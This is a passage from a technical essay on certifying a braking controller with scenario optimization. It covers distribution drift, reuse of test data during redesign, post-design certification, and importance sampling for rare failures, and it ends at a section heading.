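At Δ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 753, drift adds only 0.04 percentage points to the risk level. The bound also loosens, because under drift the C(N, 5) groups are no longer equally probable and the symmetry argument behind the binomial sum fails. With β = 10⁻⁶, 753 episodes now certify a risk level of 5.5%, and certifying 5% takes about 850 episodes.

This argument uses Δ only to bound how fast a controller's failure rate can change. If cars on the road change colour, the total variation distance grows, but no braking controller fails more often. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) similarly measure drift by how much it changes the expected loss of the functions being learned, and get bounds at least as tight as those based on total variation distance.

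### How far back to look

A window of recent episodes must be long enough to support a strong certificate but short enough to exclude stale episodes. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarizes the classical version of this trade-off for learning a classifier. If the distribution drifts by at most Δ per step, training on the last r examples with a class of VC dimension ν gives a statistical error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of order rΔ. The best window is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which earlier work had shown to be the best possible.

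Scenario programs do better because their statistical term falls roughly like 1/N. Minimizing ε′ + Δ(N + 6)/2 for the braking controller, with β = 10⁻⁶, gives:

| Drift per episode | Best window | Certified level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 1.05% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 | 3.1% |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,730 | 5.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 850 | 9.2% |

If the drift per episode is above 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, this bound can't certify 5% with any window. But seasonal drift depends on calendar time, so a fleet that records ten times as many episodes per day has a tenth of the drift per episode. In the seasonal example, this would lower the certified level from 3.1% to 1.05%.

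The engineers must know Δ to use the table, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without it. It starts with a window of one example and keeps doubling the window until, for some function in the class, the averages over the last r and the last 2r examples differ by more than sampling error could explain. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. But that error still includes the unknown drift, so the engineers don't learn what failure rate to put on the certificate. The algorithm's allowance for sampling error also carries a factor of 21. At β = 10⁻⁶, with the usual constants, that allowance alone stays above 5% until the window holds more than two million episodes. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) replaces the fixed measure of complexity with one estimated from the sample, for learning a whole distribution over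 discrete outcomes.

A window limits how many episodes the engineers may count toward the certificate, but they can keep older ones in the program as fixed constraints. The argument above still holds with any extra convex constraints, provided that some controller satisfies all the constraints. The certificate is then based on last month's traffic, and the controller also remains safe in the icy conditions recorded last winter, though it brakes more harshly.

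When drift is seasonal, engineers can also select records by condition instead of by age. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Chance-constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Ambient Wind Conditions* (2023) applies the scenario approach to deciding how much each power plant should generate when wind forecasts may be wrong. To avoid mixing forecast errors from all past weather, the method keeps only records from conditions similar to the present ones. It assumes that similar conditions still produce the same errors, an assumption that new turbines or a new forecasting model would break.

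### Ageing ambiguity sets and weights

If engineers know how a quantity changes over time, they can update old samples instead of discarding them. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019), in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, consider a random state that follows known dynamics, with each sample taken from a separate trajectory at a different time. They compute where each sampled state would be now. If the computation is exact, the updated samples are independent draws from the current distribution, however old they are. The ambiguity set is a ball around the updated samples in Wasserstein distance, a form of transport distance.

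With numerical errors or bounded disturbances, a sample of age a may be off by up to K(e^(La) − 1), where K reflects the size of the errors and L how fast the dynamics amplify them. The radius then gains a term that is roughly the average of these errors. For K = 1, L = 0.1 and a sample every 0.1 time units, this term is 0.05 with 10 samples, 0.72 with 100 and about 2,200 with 1,000. Adding samples is guaranteed to shrink the set only up to a certain number, which Boskos and colleagues call the effective sampling horizon. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) extends the method to noisy measurements of part of the state. The method would suit brake pads that wear at a known rate, but nobody has equations for how drivers' habits change.

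Weighting recent data more heavily requires no model. Barber and colleagues give the i-th of n old points a weight such as ρ^(n+1−i), with ρ below 1, and build the prediction interval from the weighted quantile of past errors. With Δ = 10⁻⁴ and 753 points, weighting with ρ = 0.99 lowers the bound on lost coverage from 7.5 percentage points to 2.0. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target over a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it. The engineers must choose the weights before seeing the data, but they lose no average coverage if there is no drift.

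Weighting reduces precision. With ρ = 0.99, 753 weighted points give only about as much precision as 199 equally weighted ones, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the coverage of any one calibrated interval can then vary widely around its average. It is also not obvious how to use weights in a program that requires safety in every episode. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) instead uses them to learn how many scenarios a repeatedly solved program needs. In a path-planning test with a moving obstacle, it weighted the data from step t in proportion to t, and the violation probability stayed within its limit as often as required. Its convergence proof covers only programs with a fixed number of determining scenarios.

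### Adjusting on the road

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the drift. It adjusts a working miss rate α_t after every observation:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target share of misses, λ is a step size, and err_t is 1 for a miss (an outcome outside the prediction set) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next set. Summing the updates over T steps shows that the observed share of misses differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(λT). α_t stays bounded because below 0 the set contains every outcome, so no miss can occur, and above 1 the set is empty, so every outcome is a miss. The difference therefore shrinks at rate 1/T on any data sequence, even one that an adversary chooses.

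With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.005, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,000 steps. With λ = 0.05, this takes 2,000 steps, but a single miss then moves α_t from 0.05 to 0.0025. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for safety analysis with learned models, notes the same trade-off between speed and stability. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster by also revising the past errors used to build its prediction sets, but its guarantee still applies only in the long run.

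We can infer little about any particular stop from a long-run share, just as with the pooled failure rate of the mixed and uniform fleets. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) objects that the standard update counts every violation equally, so a scratched bumper counts as much as a fatal crash. In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this adaptive approach the least restrictive way to handle distribution shift, but with weaker, asymptotic guarantees. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes an alternative that combines drift detection with recalibration. Its error rates are close to the best possible within the classes of methods studied, but it doesn't guarantee the long-run share on every sequence.

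The proof also relies on a fallback that is always correct, which a prediction set has because it can grow to include every outcome. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines the update with a learned filter meant to keep a controller safe. But no braking margin makes a car safe in every situation, so the car's equivalent of the infinite set is to stay parked.

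### Different shifts, different remedies

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested what happens to a certificate after the distribution changes. They certified the precision of selective predictors, which answer only when they seem reliable enough. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct, and the default target was 90%. The shift experiments used CLINC150, a collection of user requests that a program must sort by intent. In its official test set, 18.18% of requests are outside the program's scope, compared with 6.25% in the pool used for certification. The experiments ran 30 repetitions with each of five trained models, across eleven shift scenarios fixed in advance.

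Some scenarios changed only how common out-of-scope requests were. When such requests made up 30% of traffic, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the certification data by the exact ratios restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, the system answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, below the target.

In the other scenarios, the requests stayed the same but a fraction of the confident, correct answers became wrong. Reweighting cannot help here because the inputs contain no sign of the change. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered, to 51.7%. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate.

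A monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints, with 5% of the traffic labelled and a correction for repeated testing. Within 2,000 probes, its detection rate for a 2.5% shift of the second kind was only 11.3%, which presumably means that about one run in nine raised an alarm. By then the system had already served the affected traffic. The researchers created these shifts artificially in a single data set, so the percentages won't carry over to braking, but the limit on reweighting will. Reweighting can correct for a change in the share of icy roads, but if ice has become more slippery than the recordings suggest, only new recordings will help.

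### When a certificate expires

A certificate for a drifting environment needs an assumed drift rate and the dates of its oldest and newest episodes, so that readers can calculate when it expires. With a window of 3,000 and Δ = 10⁻⁵, the braking controller's bound starts at 3.1% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 episodes. It reaches 5% after about 1,870 episodes, or 17 days at 110 a day. If the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the bound starts at 4.6% and reaches 5% after only 185 episodes, less than two days. The expiry date is far more sensitive to the drift rate than to β, and the drift rate is the number with the least evidence behind it.

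The certificate should therefore also name a monitor and the size of change it can detect. A car can measure its own smallest gap at each stop, so the engineers get labels more easily than Priye and colleagues did. But distinguishing a failure rate of 6% from one of 3% still takes about 550 stops, if the monitor is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the change. At 6%, about 33 of those stops are failures. Monitoring limits how long a bad controller stays in use but doesn't prevent the first failures.

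Finally, the certificate should state what triggers renewal and what the car does in the meantime. Renewal on a fixed schedule uses the most recent window and adds 10⁻⁶ each time to the total allowed probability that a certificate is wrong, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year at 17-day intervals. After an alarm, that window probably mixes episodes from before and after the change, so the engineers should switch to a fallback, such as a lower speed limit or a wider margin, and collect new episodes under the new conditions. If the environment has settled by then, the exact binomial sum requires 459 new episodes, a little over four days of recording.

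## Reusing scenarios while a controller is being redesigned

Engineers rarely keep their first design. Even if the road never changed, they would solve the scenario program, look at where the car brakes too harshly, add a sensor input or change the cost function, and solve again on the same 753 scenarios. But the theorem covers one design rule, fixed before the data arrive. Here the final program is only the last step of that rule, which also includes the inspection and every change that followed from it.

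Suppose, as an extreme case, that the engineers study the recordings and add a lookup table to the controller. The car brakes correctly if the initial gap matches one of the 753 recorded gaps to the millimetre, and otherwise does nothing. The controller is safe in every sampled scenario and fails in almost every new one that requires braking. The final program still has five tuned parameters, so the binomial sum would certify it at 5%. Nobody would build this table on purpose, but each patch written for one recorded episode makes the controller slightly more like it.

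### Counting the designs that could have been built

A union bound covers several rules at once. If each of K programs has a chance of at most β/K of returning a controller that fails too often, the chance that any of them does so is at most β. The engineers can then solve all K on the same scenarios and pick whichever result they like. For a list of 1,000 designs written down in advance, each with at most five parameters, the simple formula gives

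N = 40 × (ln(10⁹) + 5) = 1,029,

compared with 753 for a single design. The exact binomial sum needs 616 instead of 459. By the exact sum, the 753 scenarios the engineers already have would cover a list of about 525,000 designs.

The programs in a redesign are harder to count because each one depends on what the engineers learned from the previous one. Suppose they learn one bit per round, such as whether the new controller brakes more gently than a target. Their strategy is then a tree with one first program, two possible second programs, four possible third ones, and so on, for 2³⁰ − 1 programs over 30 rounds. The engineers solve only 30 of them, but the strategy determines the whole tree before the data arrive, so the union bound applies to all of it. The simple formula gives 1,585 scenarios and the exact sum gives 917.

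Each further bit of feedback adds about 28 scenarios to the number required by the simple formula. Reading the five parameters of θ* at full computer precision reveals up to 320 bits, which adds up to almost 8,900 scenarios per round. Watching recordings of near-collisions reveals far more, and if an engineer may respond to anything in them, there is no useful list of possible responses to count.

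The tree shrinks if the engineers stop at the first favourable answer. They then write another program only if every earlier answer was "no", so 30 rounds involve 30 programs. The simple formula gives 889 scenarios for all the rounds together. The engineers must still see only the "no" after each unsuccessful round.

### Fresh scenarios for every round

Engineers who want to inspect all their data while redesigning a controller can draw new scenarios after each redesign. The old data may influence the new program in any way, because the theorem requires only that the program be fixed before the new scenarios are drawn. If the engineers plan up to 30 rounds and give each a thirtieth of β, each round needs 889 scenarios, for a total of 26,670 over 30 rounds. They can also keep the old scenarios as fixed constraints, as with old episodes under drift.

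Splitting the confidence budget across rounds only slightly increases the number of scenarios needed in each. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) lowers the confidence parameter at every iteration and finds only mild growth in that number. Fresh scenarios do not help if the new data depend on the controller already deployed; that case requires the step correction described earlier.

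Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, uses repetition to keep each program small. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw N new scenarios and solve the program.
2. Test the solution. Stop if it passes, and otherwise return to step 1.

With a perfect test, which accepts exactly those controllers whose violation probability is at most ε, the expected number of rounds is at most 1/(1 − β_N), where β_N is the binomial sum for N scenarios. If β_N is 0.4, this is 1.67 rounds, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below 10⁻⁹. For the braking controller the worst case looks like this:

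| Scenarios per program | Chance that one program meets the 5% level | Expected rounds | Expected design scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 390 | 7,800 |
| 60 | 18% | 5.5 | 333 |
| 105 | 61% | 1.6 | 173 |
| 200 | 97% | 1.03 | 205 |
| 459 | Above 99.9999% | 1.00 | 459 |

No perfect test exists in practice, so Calafiore also analyses a randomized test that runs the controller on N_o new scenarios and accepts it if the share of failures is at most some level ε′. Earlier tests rejected a controller at its first failure. With 105 scenarios per program and a test that requires 270 episodes without a failure, only about one braking controller in 620 would pass in the worst case. A test of 5,245 episodes that allows up to 183 failures passes about three in ten controllers, and its chance of accepting one with a failure probability above 5% is still below 10⁻⁶.

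The engineers would then need about three rounds and 17,000 episodes, although the solver never handles more than 105 at once. The method saves computing time but not data. This suits the problems Calafiore has in mind, such as semidefinite programs, in which each scenario requires a whole matrix to be positive semidefinite and thousands of scenarios can be too many for the solver. The test remains valid if the engineers redesign the controller between rounds, but the formula for the expected number of rounds no longer holds.

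Sequential methods add scenarios as they go. Calafiore discusses one that starts with few scenarios and grows towards the number a one-shot design would use, but objects that it can reach that number, in which case it takes more computation than solving once. According to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, methods that only add scenarios also end up with too many when the same task recurs, because they cannot reduce the number.

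When a controller is tested repeatedly, β must also be split across the rounds. If round t receives β/(t(t + 1)), the braking controller must pass 283 episodes without a failure in round 1, 361 in round 10 and 403 in round 30. Curcio and colleagues instead used the same test length for their neural network controllers at every restart, so over ten restarts the chance that some controller with a failure probability above 1% passes by luck can approach 10%.

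### A test set used more than once

Real test episodes are expensive, so engineers are tempted to reuse them. A controller that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of passing 59 test episodes in a row. But if the engineers try 1,000 such controllers on the same 59 episodes, about two will pass on average, and the engineers will notice those.

Starreveld, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ROBIST*, deal with this by splitting the data into three sets. The algorithm starts with a single scenario from the training set and repeats the following steps, 200 times in most of their experiments:

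1. Solve the program on the current scenarios.
2. Estimate from the whole training set how often the solution meets the constraint.
3. If this is too low, add a randomly chosen scenario that the solution violates. If it is high enough, remove one at random. With a small probability, do the opposite.

The validation set is then used to select the solution with the best objective value among those that appear safe enough. Picking the best of 200 favours solutions that happened to do well on the validation set, so only the third set, which has not been used yet, provides the certificate. Starreveld and colleagues considered using a union bound on the validation set instead, but found that it could be too conservative.

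If a share p of n test scenarios meets the constraint, the certified share is

p − √(p(1 − p)χ²/n),

where χ² is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, about 6.63 for 99% confidence. With 97 successes in 100 tests this gives 93%. The certificate doesn't depend on the number of decision variables, which helps in large problems. On a production plan with 15 machines and 30 products, the standard scenario program needed 74,468 scenarios and hit a ten-hour time limit. ROBIST used 3,000 data points, never put more than 96 scenarios in a program and finished in 130 seconds. Starreveld and colleagues also write that it beat the existing methods on objective value. In their two smaller instances, however, it beat only one of the rivals, and the standard scenario program did better.

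The formula is an approximation for large n, and it can be far too generous. For 97 successes in 100, the exact binomial bound at 99% confidence is 90.3%, not 93%. For 100 successes in 100, the formula gives 100%, while the exact bound is 95.5%. In the production experiment, the target was a 1% risk level at a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁹, with 1,000 test points. A plan that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, so no method could support 10⁻⁹ with that sample. The reported profit levels did hold up on a million new scenarios. Braking engineers can keep the three-way split and replace the formula with the exact binomial bound.

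When a controller fails the final test, the engineers will redesign it and want to test it again. By the single-branch argument, they can reuse the test set if a colleague keeps it and answers only "pass" or "fail", and they stop at the first pass. The same 336 episodes are then enough for up to 30 controllers, since 30 × 0.95³³⁶ is just under 10⁻⁶. But the test is hard, and a controller with a true failure rate of 1% passes only 3% of the time. The argument no longer holds once the colleague shows the engineers a failed episode.

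Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more informative protection, the reusable holdout, in 2015. For each controller, a program compares the failure rates on the training set and the holdout (the protected test set). If the two rates agree to within a threshold, the program reports the training rate, so the engineers learn almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it reports the holdout rate with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. It also adds noise to the threshold. No single holdout episode therefore has much influence on any answer, so the engineers cannot fit their design to particular episodes.

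With noise of this kind, the number of adaptive questions engineers can answer from a data set grows roughly with the square of its size. If they instead split the data into fresh parts without adding noise, the number grows only in proportion to its size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 30 answers accurate to one percentage point take about 55,000 episodes with noise and 300,000 with fresh parts. A bare pass or fail takes only 336 episodes, so the noisy holdout suits engineers who have a lot of data and need to know by how much a controller misses its target.

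### Questions the original scenarios can still answer

Engineers often want to know something about the finished controller that the program did not enforce, such as how often the car stops with at least a metre more than the required margin. Counting these stops among the 753 episodes would be misleading, because θ* was fitted to those episodes. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, prove a bound that needs no new data.

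The proof extends the design rule so that it returns θ* together with the number of sampled scenarios in which θ* lacks the extra property. A new scenario counts as handled only if θ* meets the original requirement and has the extra property in that scenario. Adding a handled scenario to the sample changes neither θ* nor the count, while adding any other scenario changes at least one of them. The extended rule therefore meets the three conditions of the general theory whenever the original rule does, and the extra property need not be related to the optimization. The complexity is at most the number of scenarios that determine θ* plus the number of others in which θ* lacks the property.

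If the braking program has five support constraints and the car stops with less than the extra metre in ten other episodes, the complexity is at most 15. With β = 10⁻⁶, solving the equation in the paper gives a bound of about 6.2% on the chance that a new stop lacks the extra metre, compared with 2% of stops in the sample.

In the paper's aircraft example, 2,000 scenarios and a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁷ bounded the risk of violating the original requirement at 1.53%. A cost limit 20% lower was violated in 71 scenarios, and its risk bound was 6.94%. The method can also give guarantees for controllers designed by heuristics. To stabilize an inverted pendulum, Carè and colleagues wanted the system's poles, which determine how it settles, to lie in a given region. That goal is hard to optimize directly, so they optimized a simpler substitute and then bounded the risk of missing the real goal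 at about 14%. When they allowed a settling time about 75% longer, the bound fell to 2.2%.

The engineers must define the extra property without looking at the sample. If they pick the threshold that makes the controller look best, they are again choosing from a list, and a list of h properties reduces the confidence to 1 − hβ. Carè and colleagues certify 100 cost levels at once with β = 10⁻⁷ each, which bounds the whole distribution of the cost with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ and lets an engineer read off any level after seeing the data. This does not extend to redesign, so engineers who dislike the 6.2% and solve again with a wider margin have used a second rule and must count it.

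*Scen-Opt* (2026), a toolbox for scenario programs, may overestimate the complexity in degenerate problems, where different sets of scenarios can determine the same solution. The bound rises with the complexity, so the certificate is still valid, only more conservative.

If the engineers know from the start that they will check both a safety margin and a comfort limit on the same scenarios, they can combine the two into one requirement, and the ordinary theorem bounds the chance of breaking either. Garatti and colleagues study the case where each requirement has its own data set, for example because several companies share a design but not their recordings. Bounding each risk separately, as for wet and dry roads, gives a valid interval for each, but it allows all the risks to be near their upper limits at once.

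That is too pessimistic, because the requirements share one decision. In a convex program with five parameters, the data sets have at most five support constraints between them. If all five come from the margin requirement, the comfort limit has none. The new theorem uses the number of support constraints in each data set to compute a joint region for the risks, which excludes combinations in which every risk is high. It requires independent scenarios within and across the data sets, the three conditions for all requirements jointly, and support constraints that together reproduce the decision with probability one. Garatti and colleagues expect that a later proof can drop the last condition.

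### When adding scenarios until the design looks good is legitimate

An engineer who starts with 100 scenarios and keeps adding more until the controller seems acceptable has many chances to stop on a sample that happens to be favorable. The practice is sound if the engineer fixes the possible sample sizes in advance and gives each size its own share of β. With six sizes, each share is β/6. By the exact sum, any sample of 501 or more scenarios then meets the 5% level, and the engineer may stop at any of the six sizes for any reason, including that they like the controller.

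Stopping earlier requires evidence from the solution itself. Garatti, Carè and Campi give a scheme for this in *Complexity is an effective observable to tune early stopping in scenario optimization* (2023). It fixes an increasing list of sample sizes, one for each possible number of support constraints. At each size, the engineers solve the problem and count the support constraints. They stop if the count is no higher than the number assigned to that size, and otherwise add scenarios to reach the next size. A low count justifies stopping because it is unlikely to occur together with a high violation probability.

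The earlier bound C(N, h)(1 − ε)^(N−h) on the chance of seeing h support constraints together with a violation probability above ε gives a two-step version for the braking controller. The engineers give each step half of β. They stop at 401 scenarios if the program has at most one support constraint, and otherwise continue to 475 and accept the result. A single step would take 459 scenarios, so they save 58 if they stop at the first step and use 16 more if they continue.

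The gain is larger in programs with many variables and few support constraints. In the smallest production problem that Starreveld and colleagues tested, with 50 machine-product combinations, early stopping used 5,678 scenarios instead of 10,580. But it took almost five hours, compared with about 12 minutes for the standard program, presumably because it had to count support constraints. The extra computing is worthwhile if each scenario requires a test drive, but if a simulator can produce scenarios with almost no effort, the engineers may as well draw all 10,580 and solve once.

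## Rare failures, importance sampling and searches for counterexamples

A risk level of 5% makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is far too high for a car on sale. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula requires 2 × 10⁶ × (13.82 + 5), or about 37.6 million independent scenarios, and the exact binomial sum still requires about 23.4 million. Other fields also set low limits. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) cites 10⁻⁴ for critical structures and for power cuts. In one of the paper's tests, ε = 10⁻⁵ required 1.9 million scenarios with three constraints each, and the ordinary scenario program found no solution in any of 100 attempts.

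Almost all of the 37.6 million braking episodes would be uneventful, so engineers want to sample dangerous ones more often. How they can do this depends on whether they are measuring a finished controller or designing a new one.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Importance sampling estimates a fixed controller's failure rate under P from situations sampled from a different distribution. The engineers draw n situations from a tilted distribution T, in which dangerous situations are more common, and give each situation δ the weight w(δ) = p(δ)/t(δ), where p and t are the densities of P and T. The estimate of V_P(θ) is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by n. A failure that is 1,000 times more likely under T than under P counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as T can produce every failure that P can produce.

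Suppose that under P, one episode in 1,000 is icy and the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one episode in 100, independently of the ice. The engineers choose a T that makes each condition occur half the time and changes nothing else. Ice and hard braking then coincide in a quarter of the episodes instead of one in 100,000, so each of these episodes has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁵. If 1,000 draws from T contain 25 failures, all in episodes with both ice and hard braking, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 4 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 20%. At that rate, the engineers would need about 25 million episodes drawn from P to see 25 failures.

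Suppose the controller also fails when a steel bridge confuses the radar on a dry road with gentle traffic, which happens in about one episode in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about 10⁻⁴. These episodes are four times rarer under T than under P, because T moved probability away from dry roads and gentle traffic, so 1,000 draws from T have a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. The engineers would then report a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ with an error of 20%, a hundred times too low, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. In the other 2.5% of cases, a single bridge failure with a weight of about 4 raises the estimate to 0.4%, 40 times too high.

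Engineers can also let an algorithm choose T. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this for a simulated motorway with six vehicles. They learned the behaviour of the other five from traffic recordings and counted an episode as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Their cross-entropy method draws episodes, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. In episodes drawn from the resulting distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. This distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous episodes as plain sampling, and up to 18 times as many for a second car that steered using camera images.

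These gains shrink when the runs used to find T are counted. At the strictest threshold for the first car, 100,000 tilted runs gave 19.8 dangerous episodes per million with a standard error of 8.9, while 100,000 plain runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1. But the search for T had already used 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5.8. For the camera-based car, the search took only 20,000 runs, and tilting reduced the standard error at three of the four thresholds. However, the tilted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds, in one case 19 per 100,000 (standard error 3) against 43 (standard error 9). A missed failure region would produce this pattern, although the four comparisons share the same runs and the gap may be partly chance.

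Feng and colleagues (2023, *Nature*) used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to attack the tested car at the right moments. Because dangerous moments are too rare for ordinary training to learn much from them, the team removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest, a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They weighted the test results to keep the estimate unbiased and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain sampling. These gains also depend on the simulator being accurate in extreme situations, where engineers have the fewest real runs to check it against.

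### Tilted samples in the design

A scenario program chooses its controller after seeing the samples, so the engineers don't know in advance which failures T has to cover, and T must work for every controller the program could return. In *Chance-constrained problems and rare events* (2014), Barrera, Homem-de-Mello and colleagues choose the tilted distribution to reduce the variance uniformly over an approximation of the feasible decisions. According to Choi and colleagues, their method relies on special structure, such as independent yes-or-no uncertainties.

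Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, use a set C that contains every failure of every controller still under consideration. A controller can then fail only inside C, so

V_P(θ) = P(C) × V_C(θ),

where V_C is the violation probability for scenarios drawn from P but restricted to C. The engineers can certify V_C at the much looser level ε/P(C). If they can prove that no candidate fails outside a set with probability 10⁻⁵, then ε = 10⁻⁶ becomes a risk level of 0.1 and the braking program needs only 377 scenarios. Drawing situations from P until 377 of them fall in C takes about 37.7 million draws, so the method saves no random numbers. It does save simulating and solving for the other 99.999%.

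The difficulty is finding C. In one of their examples, a regulator wants the smallest rescue fund that keeps all 15 insurers solvent with probability 99.9%. Any fund that meets this target must let each insurer survive all but the worst 0.1% of its own losses. Insolvency therefore requires at least one insurer to have a loss in its worst 0.1%, which happens in at most 1.5% of cases. Their program needs about 2,000 scenarios instead of more than 200,000 under an older bound, or about 800 instead of 53,000 under the simple formula. The solution met the target in all 1,000 repetitions. *Importance sampling approach to chance-constrained DC optimal power flow* (2021) applies a similar idea to power grids, drawing all its scenarios from outside an inner region of the possible disturbances.

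Another approach makes the disturbances larger instead of restricting them. *Scenario Approximations of Chance Constraints* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2004 preprint, published in a book in 2006) introduced it to make the sample size grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives a later version for ε up to 0.01. The engineers draw disturbances from a normal distribution and multiply them by c = 1.8z, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, z is 4.75 and c is about 8.6. If a controller is safe in at least three quarters of these amplified situations, it fails in at most a share ε of the real ones.

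The program therefore has to certify only 25%, whatever ε is, and the simple formula gives 151 scenarios. Nemirovski's formula gives 96. In this case his proof bounds the chance of a bad sample only at about 0.005, but the exact binomial sum shows that 84 scenarios are enough to keep it below 10⁻⁶.

The theorem assumes that, for a fixed controller, the system's response is linear in the disturbances, apart from a constant. It also assumes that the set of safe responses is convex and that the normal distribution dominates the real one, meaning that every convex function has at least as high an average under the normal distribution as under the real one. Independent disturbances with mean zero and known limits satisfy this last condition, so the guarantee covers all such distributions. In the braking example, the theorem could cover the accelerations of the vehicle ahead, but not unknown grip,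 because grip multiplies the braking command.

Amplified sampling makes the design very cautious. Suppose the engineers choose a single margin that must exceed a normally distributed disturbance. A margin of 4.75 standard deviations gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. With one parameter, the simple formula requires 119 amplified draws. The program sets the margin to the largest draw, which averages about 22 of the original standard deviations.

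The method also bounds the failure rate without estimating it. In an example from Nemirovski, the system faces 100 independent normal disturbances, and the test multiplies them by nine. The two distributions overlap so little that importance weights are useless. A short test with the larger disturbances can still show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, but not whether it is near 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁶.

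Choi and colleagues draw ordinary scenarios instead of tilted ones and tighten the requirement. In a portfolio problem, for example, a loss limit of 1,000 becomes 1,000/s, with s above 1. The simple formula then gives the number of scenarios for the risk level ε^(1/s^α), where α describes how fast the tails of the distribution fall (2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one). With s = 1.2, α = 2, one variable, ε = 10⁻³ and 99% confidence, they need 1,359 scenarios instead of 11,211. The same s and α would reduce the braking controller's 37.6 million scenarios to about 552,000.

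The experiments covered three problems, with 100 repetitions each and ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, and the median violation probabilities were below the target. The solutions had slightly worse objective values than those of the ordinary program. But the distributions were Weibull, normal and lognormal, chosen to satisfy the assumption about tails. The theorem is also asymptotic. For any κ above zero, it gives V ≤ ε^(1−κ) once ε is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. With κ = 0.1, a target of 10⁻⁶ becomes a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The method is therefore a good way to find a controller, but engineers would need another argument to certify that controller at a particular ε.

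### Half ordinary situations, half dangerous ones

Engineers can include dangerous cases without assuming that they have found all of them. Let H be any distribution of dangerous situations that they can sample from, such as hard braking on ice. For each scenario they toss a fair coin, and draw from P if it shows heads and from H if it shows tails. The scenarios are independent draws from the mixture M = ½P + ½H, so the scenario theorem applies to M. Since a controller's failure rate under M is the average of its failure rates under P and H,

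V_P(θ) + V_H(θ) = 2V_M(θ).

Neither term can be negative, so each is at most 2V_M(θ), which is the density-ratio bound with a ratio of 2. To keep both failure rates at or below 5%, the engineers certify that V_M(θ) is at most 2.5%, which takes 1,506 scenarios. A poor choice of H at most doubles the number of scenarios, and may make the controller brake more harshly than it needs to.

Suppose H is P restricted to the episodes with both ice and hard braking, which make up 10⁻⁵ of P. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the controller fails in at most 5% of these episodes, so they contribute at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ to its failure rate on the road. For everything else, including the steel bridge, the certificate gives only the 5% bound. To claim a total failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the engineers must show by other means that the controller almost never fails outside ice and hard braking. Sampling only from H would give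 no bound on those other failures.

The mixture also stabilizes estimates of a fixed controller's failure rate. No weight can exceed 2, so the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling with the same number of runs. But it can still miss rare failures that nobody suspected. About 500 of 1,000 mixed draws are ordinary episodes, and 500 successes rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

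### Searching for failures

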